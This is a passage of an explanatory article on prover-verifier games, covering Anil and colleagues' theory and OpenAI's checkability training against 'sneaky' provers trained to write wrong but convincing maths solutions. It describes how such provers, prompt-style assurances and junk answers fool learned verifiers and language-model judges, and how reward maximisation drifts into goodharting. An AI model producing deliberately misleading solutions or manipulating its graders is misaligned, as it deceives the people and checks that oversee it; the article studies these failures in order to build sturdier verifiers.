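# Verifiers trained to resist misleading solutions

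## What it takes to catch a misleading solution

A verifier is a program, a trained model or a person that reads a proposed solution and decides whether to accept it. Developers of language models use verifiers to choose among candidate answers and to supply the reward during training. Most verifiers have only had to handle mistakes that a model makes by accident, and solutions meant to mislead are harder to judge. Since 2021 researchers have tried to prepare verifiers for such solutions with prover-verifier games, in which provers learn to convince a verifier while the verifier learns to judge their solutions correctly.

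A school puzzle in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) illustrates the difficulty of catching a misleading solution. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is therefore 9 and her father is 45. OpenAI trained a large language model to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. One solution from the first round of training correctly reached 5 × 9 but gave the product as 36. Another, from the third round, repeated the puzzle's words correctly ("three times as old") but then multiplied Aliya's age by five, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

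A calculator can catch the 36 but not the 75, because 3 × 5 is 15 and 5 × 15 is 75. The mistake behind the 75 was turning a sentence into a multiplication, and a reader can find it only by going back to the question.

The prover is the model that supplies the solution. OpenAI's prover played two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong solution, such as the 75 (a false acceptance), or by rejecting a correct one, such as a sound derivation of 45 (a false rejection). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a verifier by its chance of accepting a correct solution and its chance of accepting a wrong one, and lets both vary from problem to problem. Many verifiers give a number, the verifier score, and leave the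 user to set the passing mark. A higher mark lets fewer wrong solutions through but rejects more correct ones.

Catching a misleading solution also requires deciding what counts as "correct". Suppose another solution makes Shawna 15, as the misleading one does, and then multiplies by three to get 45. Both steps are wrong, but the final answer is right. A verifier that checks answers should accept this solution, while one that checks reasoning should reject it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls these outcome verification and process verification, and notes that outcome verifiers are easier to train because labelling every step by hand takes a lot of work.

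The choice affects how to read the experiments. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems used in much of the later work, and trained verifiers on model-written solutions to them. They marked each solution by its final answer alone, and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would pass as correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also used only the final answer to mark solutions when training their verifier, but they told their human judges to assess "the validity of the whole solution". A careful person would judge the 15-then-45 solution differently from its training label.

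### Completeness, soundness and robustness

A good verifier should have two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions from a helpful prover. Soundness means that no prover in the class under consideration can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. A verifier needs both, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting every solution or perfectly complete by accepting every solution.

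Soundness concerns every prover in a class, including those nobody has built yet, whereas completeness involves only one cooperative prover. Kirchner and colleagues restrict the class to models of the same family as the helpful prover, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, architecture and training. A verifier that is sound in this sense may still fail against a stronger model. Their version of completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) drops that requirement, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

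Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that no neural network will meet either standard perfectly. They look for a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions found by a prover with a limited amount of optimisation. Soundness is then a matter of degree, usually called robustness, meaning how much optimisation a prover needs before the verifier falsely accepts. They measure it by training a new sneaky prover against a finished verifier and counting the training steps until its wrong solutions succeed. Each measurement is specific to one prover and its optimisation budget, and they concede that there is no simple way to check a verifier against all sneaky provers in the family.

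### Kinds of verifier

Some verifiers are exact programs that compare a final answer with a stored one or run code against a set of tests, so fluent prose has no effect on them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used answer-matching programs. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct (precision), but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average (recall), because hand-written rules miss equivalents such as 0.5π and 90°. Tests for code make the opposite error and accept any program whose bugs fall outside the cases they cover.

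A learned scorer is a neural network that reads a problem and a solution and outputs a number. Cobbe and colleagues built one by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each as correct or incorrect, and training a language model to estimate, after every word-piece, the probability that the solution is correct. They found that a large solution-writer with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly. Such heuristics can work well against accidental mistakes, but a sneaky prover can easily satisfy them.

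A language-model judge is a language model prompted in ordinary text to say whether an answer is correct, usually after writing out some reasoning. It can recognize that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same, which a string comparison cannot. But the solution is part of the text the judge reads, so a sentence inserted there ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct") can sway the verdict. Judges also tend to fail on the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges.

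People are the remaining kind of verifier, and for much of this research they are the one that matters in the end. They read for meaning, but slowly and with limited patience. Legibility is how easily and accurately people can judge whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for people partly because human judgement is expensive to collect. Experiments are needed to show whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check, because the definitions don't guarantee it.

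### Why accuracy on ordinary mistakes says little

The usual test of a verifier measures its accuracy on solutions from a model that was trying to be correct, so each kind of mistake counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong solution except those that multiply by the wrong number from the puzzle, and that this mistake makes up 5% of the model's mistakes. The verifier catches 95% of the model's mistakes, but it accepts every solution from a prover that always makes this one.

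A verifier can improve on average and still get worse at judging answers meant to mislead it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers, and on a fixed test its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But when they gave it wrong answers that opened with an assurance that they were correct, it accepted 35% of them, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

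Repetition makes a low error rate look less comfortable too. If each wrong solution has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one in ten attempts is 40%. To hold that chance to 5% over 50 attempts, its false-acceptance rate would need to be about 0.1%. The assumed 5% is not pessimistic. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model instructed to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions convinced a smaller model in 6.1% of 198 runs. This rose to 9.1% when the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. The paper notes that these are two particular strategies and do not bound what an adaptive prover could do.

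Real attempts are not independent, so the 92% is not a forecast. At the opposite extreme, 5% of problems have a wrong solution that the verifier always accepts and the rest have none. The average rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts succeed on only 5% of problems, the same as one attempt. Actual models fall somewhere in between. Iyengar gives an example from problem solving, where one small model solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

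Dependence between attempts means that repeated attempts fool the verifier on fewer problems. But where the verifier has a weakness, the same wrong solution keeps working. Consulting the verifier again doesn't help much either. If a wrong answer convinces the verifier 75% of the time, a majority vote of three independent verdicts accepts that answer 84% of the time.

Even when the prover has no intent to mislead, selecting the solutions that a verifier accepts also leaves a larger share of wrong ones on harder problems. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, about 87% of the accepted solutions are correct on problems that the prover solves 27% of the time. With the same verifier, only about 15% are correct on problems that the prover solves 1% of the time.

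Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, saw this pattern when they asked human experts to re-mark mathematical solutions that a verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language-model judges marking the same solutions found far fewer errors, so a team that audited its verifier with another model would have underestimated how many there were. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same effect in code. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and faulty programs pass the tests on the hard ones that remain. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the effect in 2021. Choosing the highest-scoring solution worked better as they sampled up to 400 candidates per problem, but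 worse beyond that, which they attributed to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

### Opponents that learn, and opponents from outside

Sampling many solutions and keeping one that passes doesn't change the model, so the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to pass than the first. Training a prover against the verifier with reinforcement learning lets later attempts build on earlier ones. The model writes a batch of solutions, a rule assigns each one a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded solutions more probable before the model writes the next batch. A sneaky prover gets a high reward when its solution is wrong and the verifier scores it highly. If 5% of its wrong solutions pass at first and they share a trick, training makes the trick more frequent and the acceptance rate climbs. Training can thus lead the prover to routinely exploit a weakness that was too rare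 to show up in an average. Kirchner and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, which limits how strange the solutions become, but the prover is still rewarded for fooling the verifier.

All of this requires ground-truth labels, trusted records of whether a solution's final answer is right. The labels are used to train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They are also used to reward the provers, because without them nobody could tell whether a sneaky prover had earned its reward with a wrong solution or had simply solved the problem. School mathematics works well here because every problem has one short answer. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues had other workers re-solve all of their problems, then repaired or discarded the disputed ones, and a further check of a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7%.

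After training, a verifier such as OpenAI's has to judge solutions without being given the correct answer. The programs and judges that Huang and colleagues studied have an easier task, because they compare each response with a reference answer. OpenAI lists the need for labels and its use of a single dataset among the limits of its work.

An outside attacker need not behave like a trained prover. Huang and colleagues assembled thirteen kinds of junk answer, including a lone opening brace, gibberish and text that tries to instruct the judge, and every language-model judge that wrote out its reasoning accepted at least some of them. A verifier that has learned to spot subtle slips in word problems may never have been trained on answers like these, and a soundness claim limited to provers from one model family does not cover outside attackers. Kirchner and colleagues say that a fuller test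 of their verifiers would add the standard attacks on language models, both those that use access to a model's internal weights and those that use only its inputs and outputs.

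## The first prover-verifier games: who must commit first

Training a verifier against a prover does not guarantee a sound verifier, even when both networks are capable enough. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game and showed that its outcome depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies. With the same networks and rewards, one order leads to a verifier that no prover can fool, while another leads to a verifier that learns nothing from the prover.

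Their game covers yes-or-no questions. In one task, each problem is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue cells containing one plus sign, three cells across, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the whole grid. The verifier can inspect only part of it and relies on the prover's message to decide where to look. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The two rewards agree when the plus is blue, so the prover does best by pointing to it, but they conflict when the plus is red, and the prover then does best by pointing to whichever patch looks most like a blue plus.

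Each network trains to reduce a loss:

verifier's loss = average of −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log p(1 | x, z)

Here x is the instance, z is the prover's message, y is the right answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and p(1 | x, z) is the probability the verifier gives to "yes" after seeing x and z. The two formulas differ only in which answer they reward. Suppose the verifier puts 90% on "yes". If "yes" is right, both players have a loss of about 0.11. If "no" is right, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.30.

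Completeness and soundness here concern only "yes" answers. Completeness means that some prover can get the verifier to answer "yes" whenever that is correct, and soundness means that no prover can do so when it is wrong.

### Eight orders of play

Training can settle at a Nash equilibrium or a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader fixes its strategy first, taking into account that the follower will then choose the best reply to it. A tax authority that publishes its audit rules is in the leader's position, because it needs rules that still work after taxpayers have read them.

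A network's strategy is its weights, which determine how it responds to every input. A verifier that commits before it receives the instance still takes the grid as input when it gives its verdict, but it can't choose its weights to suit that one grid.

The prover and verifier can choose their strategies at the same time, or either can go first, and the problem instance can be revealed at any point in the sequence, which gives eight possible orders. For each order, Anil and colleagues worked out whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound verifier.

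| Order of choices | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound verifier? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
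| Prover, verifier, instance | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its weights after seeing the instance. Suppose the grid contains a blue plus. A verifier that always outputs "yes" has zero loss on that grid, so its loss gives it no incentive to inspect the cells or the message. It will also output "yes" on the next grid, even if the plus there is red.

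Flood-the-zone takes its name from a media strategy of spreading so much bad information that people can no longer tell what is true. It arises when the prover commits first, and the proof shows why with a tiny game. The instance is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the right answer is "yes" when the bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can commit either to sending the bit or to always sending 2.

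If the prover commits to sending the bit, the verifier's best reply is to say "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0. The prover then has zero loss when the bit is 1, but an infinite loss when it is 0, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero. If the prover commits to sending 2, the verifier's best reply is to put 50% on each answer, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 on every instance. The prover therefore does best by sending 2, which carries no information about the bit.

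This result holds even without the infinite loss. A verifier that responds optimally to the prover assigns each message a probability of "yes" equal to the true share of "yes" instances among those that produce it, so its average probability of "yes" is 50% whatever the prover sends. The prover can only change how that 50% is spread across instances. A partly informative prover might get 90% on half of the instances and 10% on the other half, for an average loss of (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 ≈ 1.20. Getting 50% on every instance gives an average loss of only 0.69.

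When the two players choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the instance, every complete and sound pair is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs. Suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier ignores the message and puts 50% on each answer. If only the prover changes and starts sending the bit, the verifier still ignores it and nothing changes. If only the verifier changes and starts saying "yes" only to the message 1, it never receives that message and gets every "yes" instance wrong. Both would do better if the verifier could rely on informative messages, but neither can bring this about alone. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

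A verifier that commits first can find a reliable rule by itself. Suppose it accepts only the message 1, which the prover cannot send when the bit is 0. The prover's best reply is to send 1 when the bit is 1, and the verifier's loss falls to zero. If the verifier also accepted the message 2, the prover could send 2 when the bit is 0, and the verifier's loss would be higher than under the stricter rule. The verifier has to commit before the prover replies because otherwise a weakness in its rule would not raise its loss. It also has to commit before the instance arrives, so that a constant answer is wrong on half of the instances.

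Anil and colleagues proved in general that if the verifier commits first and the instance comes later, a pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when it is complete and sound. The proof assumes that a complete and sound verifier exists among the strategies available to the verifier network. That is plausible for problems such as large searches, where a small network may be able to check a proposed answer that it could never find. If the network has no way to check an answer, the theorem does not apply.

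The theorem also requires a verifier that never errs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that this severely limits the result, because proof systems of this kind with no chance of false acceptance cover only NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" instance has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The paper also shows that equilibria no longer correspond to good verifiers once some error is allowed. In its example with four possible inputs, the verifier accepts every "yes" instance and accepts "no" instances with probability at most 5/8. This is a valid proof system by the usual standard, since the two error rates add up to less than one. But the prover and verifier are not in equilibrium, because the prover can lower its loss by switching to a message that succeeds more often on a "no" instance.

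Hammond and Adam-Day also claim the reverse, that an equilibrium can give an invalid verifier, but their calculation for this half is inconsistent. In it, the verifier accepts one message only part of the time, although all three rules it mixes accept that message.

### The proof for worked solutions

In a yes-or-no game, the instance determines whether the prover is helping or misleading, but a word problem has both correct and incorrect solutions, and the prover could write either. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave the prover helpful and sneaky roles and proved a similar theorem for the game in which the verifier commits first.

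Their verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Its loss on a solution is zero if the score equals the label (1 for a correct final answer, 0 for an incorrect one) and positive otherwise, and it averages this loss over the solutions from both roles. The prover's reward is higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it increases with the verifier's score. They prove that the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound.

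1. The verifier can reach zero loss. It could give 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one, and its loss would then be zero whatever the provers wrote. Losses are never negative, so a verifier with a positive loss could do better by switching to that strategy. At equilibrium its loss must be zero.
2. Suppose the verifier gives a score above zero to some wrong solution to some problem. The sneaky prover's best reply on that problem is the wrong solution with the highest score. That score is at least as high as the one the verifier gave to the first wrong solution, so it is also above zero.
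3. The verifier's loss on this reply is positive, because the label is 0 and the score isn't. The problem comes up with some probability, so the verifier's average loss is positive too, which contradicts step 1. The verifier must therefore give every wrong solution a score of exactly zero, and that is soundness.
4. The helpful prover's best reply is always a correct solution, because any correct solution earns more than any wrong one. Zero loss means that the verifier gives that solution a score of 1, and that is completeness.

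Conversely, if the verifier is complete and sound, no player gains by changing strategy. The helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover scores zero for any wrong solution and would earn even less for a correct one. The verifier's loss is already zero.

Kirchner and colleagues assert that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium but don't derive it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives the reason, which is the perfect classifier in step 1. It also notes that the equilibrium verifier need not be that classifier. The verifier has to reject every wrong solution, but it only has to accept the correct solutions that the helpful prover writes. In the puzzle about Shawna's father, a verifier could reject a sound derivation of 45 because its layout was unfamiliar and still be at equilibrium, as long as the helpful prover used a layout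 the verifier accepted.

The argument relies mostly on the second step, which requires a very capable sneaky prover. The theorem assumes that the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, so the sneaky prover can produce any wrong solution that would fool the verifier. It also assumes exact best replies, so the prover never overlooks such a solution. A real prover is a language model that can produce only a limited range of solutions, and reinforcement learning may miss a weakness in the verifier. The verifier's training loss could then be zero even though some wrong solution would get a high score.

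The first and third steps require labels because the verifier's loss compares each score with a known right answer. The proof assumes that this answer is available for every problem and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

The first step also needs a verifier that can reach zero loss. The theorem doesn't limit the verifier's strength, and a strong enough one could reach zero by solving every problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the reasoning. A small verifier may have no strategy with zero loss, in which case the proof fails at its first step. Anil and colleagues assume that a suitable verifier exists. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their language models don't match the theorem's assumptions and that nothing guarantees that training will find an equilibrium. They based a practical training method on the theorem's order of play.

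### Two small tasks and a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues didn't train for the Stackelberg equilibrium that their theorem supports either, because working out how the prover would respond to every small change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. They updated the two networks in turn with ordinary gradient steps, which aims for a Nash equilibrium, and then tested whether the result was also a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. This is consistent with their theory, since every such Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

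Their simpler task, the binary erasure channel, is a larger version of the single-bit game. The prover sends one of sixteen tokens. It can't send 1 when the bit is 0 or 0 when the bit is 1, so a 1 proves that the bit is 1. It can always send any of the other tokens, which carry no information by themselves.

They also proved what gradient descent does in this game, provided that a small smoothing term keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1. When the players choose at the same time, and the verifier learns much faster than the prover, the prover ends up always sending 1 when the bit is 1, and the verifier says "yes" only to that token. When the prover leads, training drives it to send only the uninformative tokens. In the experiment, where the players took turns and the verifier made five updates for every prover update, the verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations.

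In the task with the plus sign, the prover is a small image network that turns the grid into a message of 32 numbers. The verifier converts the message into the positions of four windows on the grid, zooms in on each, and classifies what it finds. After training, the prover's message gave the location of the blue plus whenever there was one, and the verifier consistently positioned one of its windows so that the plus appeared in the same place within it. The verifier learned to check the location this way without being programmed to. On grids with a red plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch available, and the verifier rejected it.

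For this task, Anil and colleagues first trained the prover for 100 steps to answer the question itself, which brought it to about 80% accuracy. They did this to guard against the coordination problem, so that the prover's early messages would carry information and the verifier wouldn't learn to ignore them. They also gave the prover extra updates, up to fifteen at a time, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75%. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that a leader should learn more slowly than its follower, so that the follower has time to find its best reply. The extra prover updates are therefore closer to the order in Anil and colleagues' theorem than the five verifier updates in the bit task.

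A verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of soundness. Some feature of the prover's messages may happen to differ between "yes" and "no" instances, and the verifier can score well by detecting that feature without checking anything. A prover whose messages lacked this difference would fool it. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover against it for another 500 steps. They also removed the prover and used the L-BFGS optimisation algorithm to adjust each message directly to maximise the verifier's probability of accepting it.

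The two attacks correspond to the two safe orders in the table. In retraining, the prover chooses its strategy after the verifier does but before the instance arrives. In adjusting a message for one grid, the prover replies after seeing the instance. The second attack is the harsher test because the attacker can work on each grid separately instead of finding a general strategy.

For comparison, they trained other verifiers with purely cooperative provers, which were rewarded when the verifier answered correctly. On both tasks and under both attacks, both kinds of verifier accepted every "yes" instance. On the "no" instances, the verifiers from the game scored 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 against directly optimised messages in the task with the plus sign. The cooperatively trained verifiers scored 0 in all four.

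These scores appear to be specificity, the share of "no" instances that the verifier rejects. The tables label them "precision", the share of accepted instances whose correct answer is "yes", but a verifier that accepts every "yes" instance can't have a precision of zero. The captions also call the measure specificity, which fits the numbers. If so, the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every "no" instance in the test.

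Cooperative training fails this way because the two networks can develop a shared code. The prover can work out the answer and signal it, perhaps by moving the windows to a particular corner, and the verifier only has to read the signal. Nothing in training penalises the verifier for relying on it. A prover that later sends the "yes" signal on every grid will always convince the verifier. Both verifiers in the comparison had the same design, so the difference came from the prover's reward during training.

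The near-perfect scores are the best the game produced, so they are less informative about how reliably it produces them. On the bit task, Anil and colleagues trained until the frozen verifier reached perfect scores. On the task with the plus sign, they picked the point in training when the verifier did best against directly optimised messages, then reported its results against that same attack, using the best of four runs. They explain that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Stopping at an arbitrary point could have produced a weaker verifier. They also acknowledge that there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but their optimisers failed to find.

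The prover also had few ways to mislead in the plus-sign task. Its message could move the verifier's windows but couldn't put anything into them, so the evidence always came from the grid. A prover that writes out a solution to a word problem supplies the text the verifier reads, so each sentence is another chance to mislead.

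## OpenAI's verifier trained against a prover told to mislead

Kirchner and colleagues train a prover to write worked solutions to school maths problems, which a much smaller verifier scores. Writing out a whole solution gives the prover much more room to mislead than if it only steered a verifier's windows. In each round of their method, checkability training, they train a verifier on a collection of correct and incorrect solutions, then hold it fixed while they train a prover against it. They add that prover's solutions to the collection for the next round.

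The verifier still commits first, but without the foresight the theorem assumes. It learns only from provers that were responding to earlier verifiers, so it sees each new trick one round after a prover finds it.

### How a round works

Kirchner and colleagues needed many problems with known answers, so they added 100,000 examples generated by ChatGPT to the GSM8K word problems. They split the enlarged set in half and trained the prover on one half and the verifier on the other. If the two models shared problems, the verifier could memorise the answers and reject wrong solutions without reading them. An algebra program produces the ground-truth label by comparing each solution's final answer with the stored answer.

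Both models come from the GPT-4 family and had some light extra training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. In the main run, the verifier's pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text) used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues measure a verifier's relative size by this ratio.

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and rewarded it for scoring the correct one higher:

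loss = average of −log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + λ × average of V²

V is the verifier score, σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and λ is a small constant. Suppose the verifier gives the correct solution 1.5 and the incorrect one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the first term is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the first term would be 1.31. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The λ term keeps the scores near zero. The published formula omits the minus sign, but the surrounding text makes clear that it was intended. In preliminary runs, a loss that compares each score with its label gave much the same training behaviour.

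In round 0, every solution in the collection comes from the original prover, which makes only accidental mistakes. In later rounds, Kirchner and colleagues replace part of the collection with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. Each earlier round supplies an equal share, and each prover's solutions are half correct and half incorrect. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same. A verifier in round 4 trains on the tricks of all the earlier rounds, so it is less likely to forget an old trick while learning a new one. OpenAI explains that a trick from one round stops working in the next, so the prover has to look for another.

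Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the collection of solutions changes. So if a sneaky prover needs more training steps to fool the verifier in round 4 than in round 1, the difference must come from the verifier's training data.

A single language model, trained with reinforcement learning, plays both prover roles. Its prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. Within each round, the verifier's scores for solutions from both roles rose steadily. The helpful prover solved more problems as training went on but lost some accuracy towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues ended a round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. Later rounds took more steps to reach that point.

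### Three ways to reward the prover

The reward has to make the prover both convincing and faithful to its role, and Kirchner and colleagues tried three formulas. Their main one takes a batch of solutions that the prover has written to one problem in one role, and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it is correct.

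Suppose four solutions have centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the one with a score of 1 is correct. The table shows what each would earn. The two alternative formulas use raw scores, which in this example are the same as the centred ones.

| Solution | Centred score | Main reward, sneaky | Main reward, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Convincingness only |
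|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, incorrect | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B, correct | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Under the main reward, a sneaky prover gains only from solution A, which is wrong and convincing. A helpful prover gains only from solution B and loses most from A, so it has the most reason to avoid the wrong solutions that would best fool the verifier.

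The main reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions, that any solution fitting the role must earn more than any solution that doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores below average earns −1, while an incorrect solution that scores half a point above average earns −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the prover to prioritize being convincing, and they found that training converged better.

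The correctness-gated reward does satisfy the theorem's conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty of −2, which in practice was lower than the verifier scores. Training went worse with this reward than with the main one. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

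The table suggests why. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover earns more for C, a wrong solution that convinces nobody, than for B, a convincing correct one, so it can gain immediately from any wrong solution. Under the main reward, B and C both earn −1, so a wrong solution earns more only if it is also convincing. This fits the training results, in which the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly but its scores rose more slowly than under the main reward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then drifted into different writing styles, which let the verifier tell the provers apart without checking the mathematics. They add that they may have tuned this version poorly or trained it for too few rounds.

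The third formula drops the roles and sets the prover's reward equal to the verifier's score. This resembles the usual way of training chatbots to maximise the score from a learned reward model. Kirchner and colleagues call this version "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The reward doesn't directly favour wrong answers, but the prover drifts into them once they become an easier way to get a high score.

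They trained each such prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of its training to the verifier's collection. In later rounds the provers generally took longer to collapse, although the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size did worse at times. But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with provers trained under the two role-based rewards, robustness improved in some rounds and not in others. A pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgement.

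### Attacking the finished verifiers

The growing number of steps in the main run is weak evidence of robustness because the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful one, and training for one role may have slowed learning in the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers only on the sneaky task, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of checkability training. They used all three rewards, and the correctness-gated and convincingness-only rewards produced attacks unlike any in these verifiers' training.

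With either role-based reward, the researchers counted an attack as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were incorrect and those incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. With the convincingness-only reward, they counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. Against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. Attacks with either the main reward or the convincingness-only reward could still exploit verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

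An attack that fails within 8,000 steps gives only a lower bound on the effort needed. Kirchner and colleagues list 4,000 steps per round for the provers in this experiment, so the attackers seem to have had up to twice as long as the provers whose solutions the verifiers had trained on. That is a reasonable margin, but it doesn't show how the verifiers would do against an attacker trained for ten times as long. All the attackers were also the same kind of model and differed only in their reward.

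Judging attacks by their average score can also hide weaknesses. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 3 on average, while a sneaky prover's wrong solutions score 5 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 2. The attack counts as a failure, although half of the wrong solutions score higher than the average correct one. If the sneaky prover wrote four independent wrong solutions and submitted the one with the highest score, it would have a 94% chance of beating that average.

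Kirchner and colleagues use their tests to rank verifiers, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports any claim that the verifiers are sound. The rankings generally show that an attacker needs more compute against larger verifiers and those from later training rounds.

The researchers also tested the verifiers without a sneaky prover. For each test problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions from a round's helpful prover and selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier from the same round then picked the solution it scored highest. Because of the equal numbers, random choice would pick a correct solution 50% of the time, and a more accurate prover would not improve the result by itself. The verifiers picked correct solutions more often in later rounds.

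This test, balanced best-of-n, applies the kind of selection pressure that made Cobbe and colleagues' verifier perform worse beyond 400 candidates, but the wrong solutions come from a prover meant to give correct ones. Each round also pairs a new verifier with a new helpful prover, so the improvement could come from a better verifier or from correct solutions that are easier to recognise. Kirchner and colleagues didn't separate these effects. The test also leaves out problems that the prover rarely gets wrong. If the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, 2,560 samples contain about 128 incorrect solutions, so the problem is excluded from any comparison with more than 256 candidates.

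### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Checkability training had similar results when the verifier was between 1/1000 and about 1/60 of the prover's size. Outside that range, it failed in two different ways.

With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One solution from round 0 of this run, to the puzzle about Shawna's father, begins by repeatedly announcing that it will define some useful concepts, then computes 3 × 5 as 190 and concludes that "he" paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions. Its score would then have little to do with correctness, and a prover that maximises the score would learn to write whatever odd text raises it.

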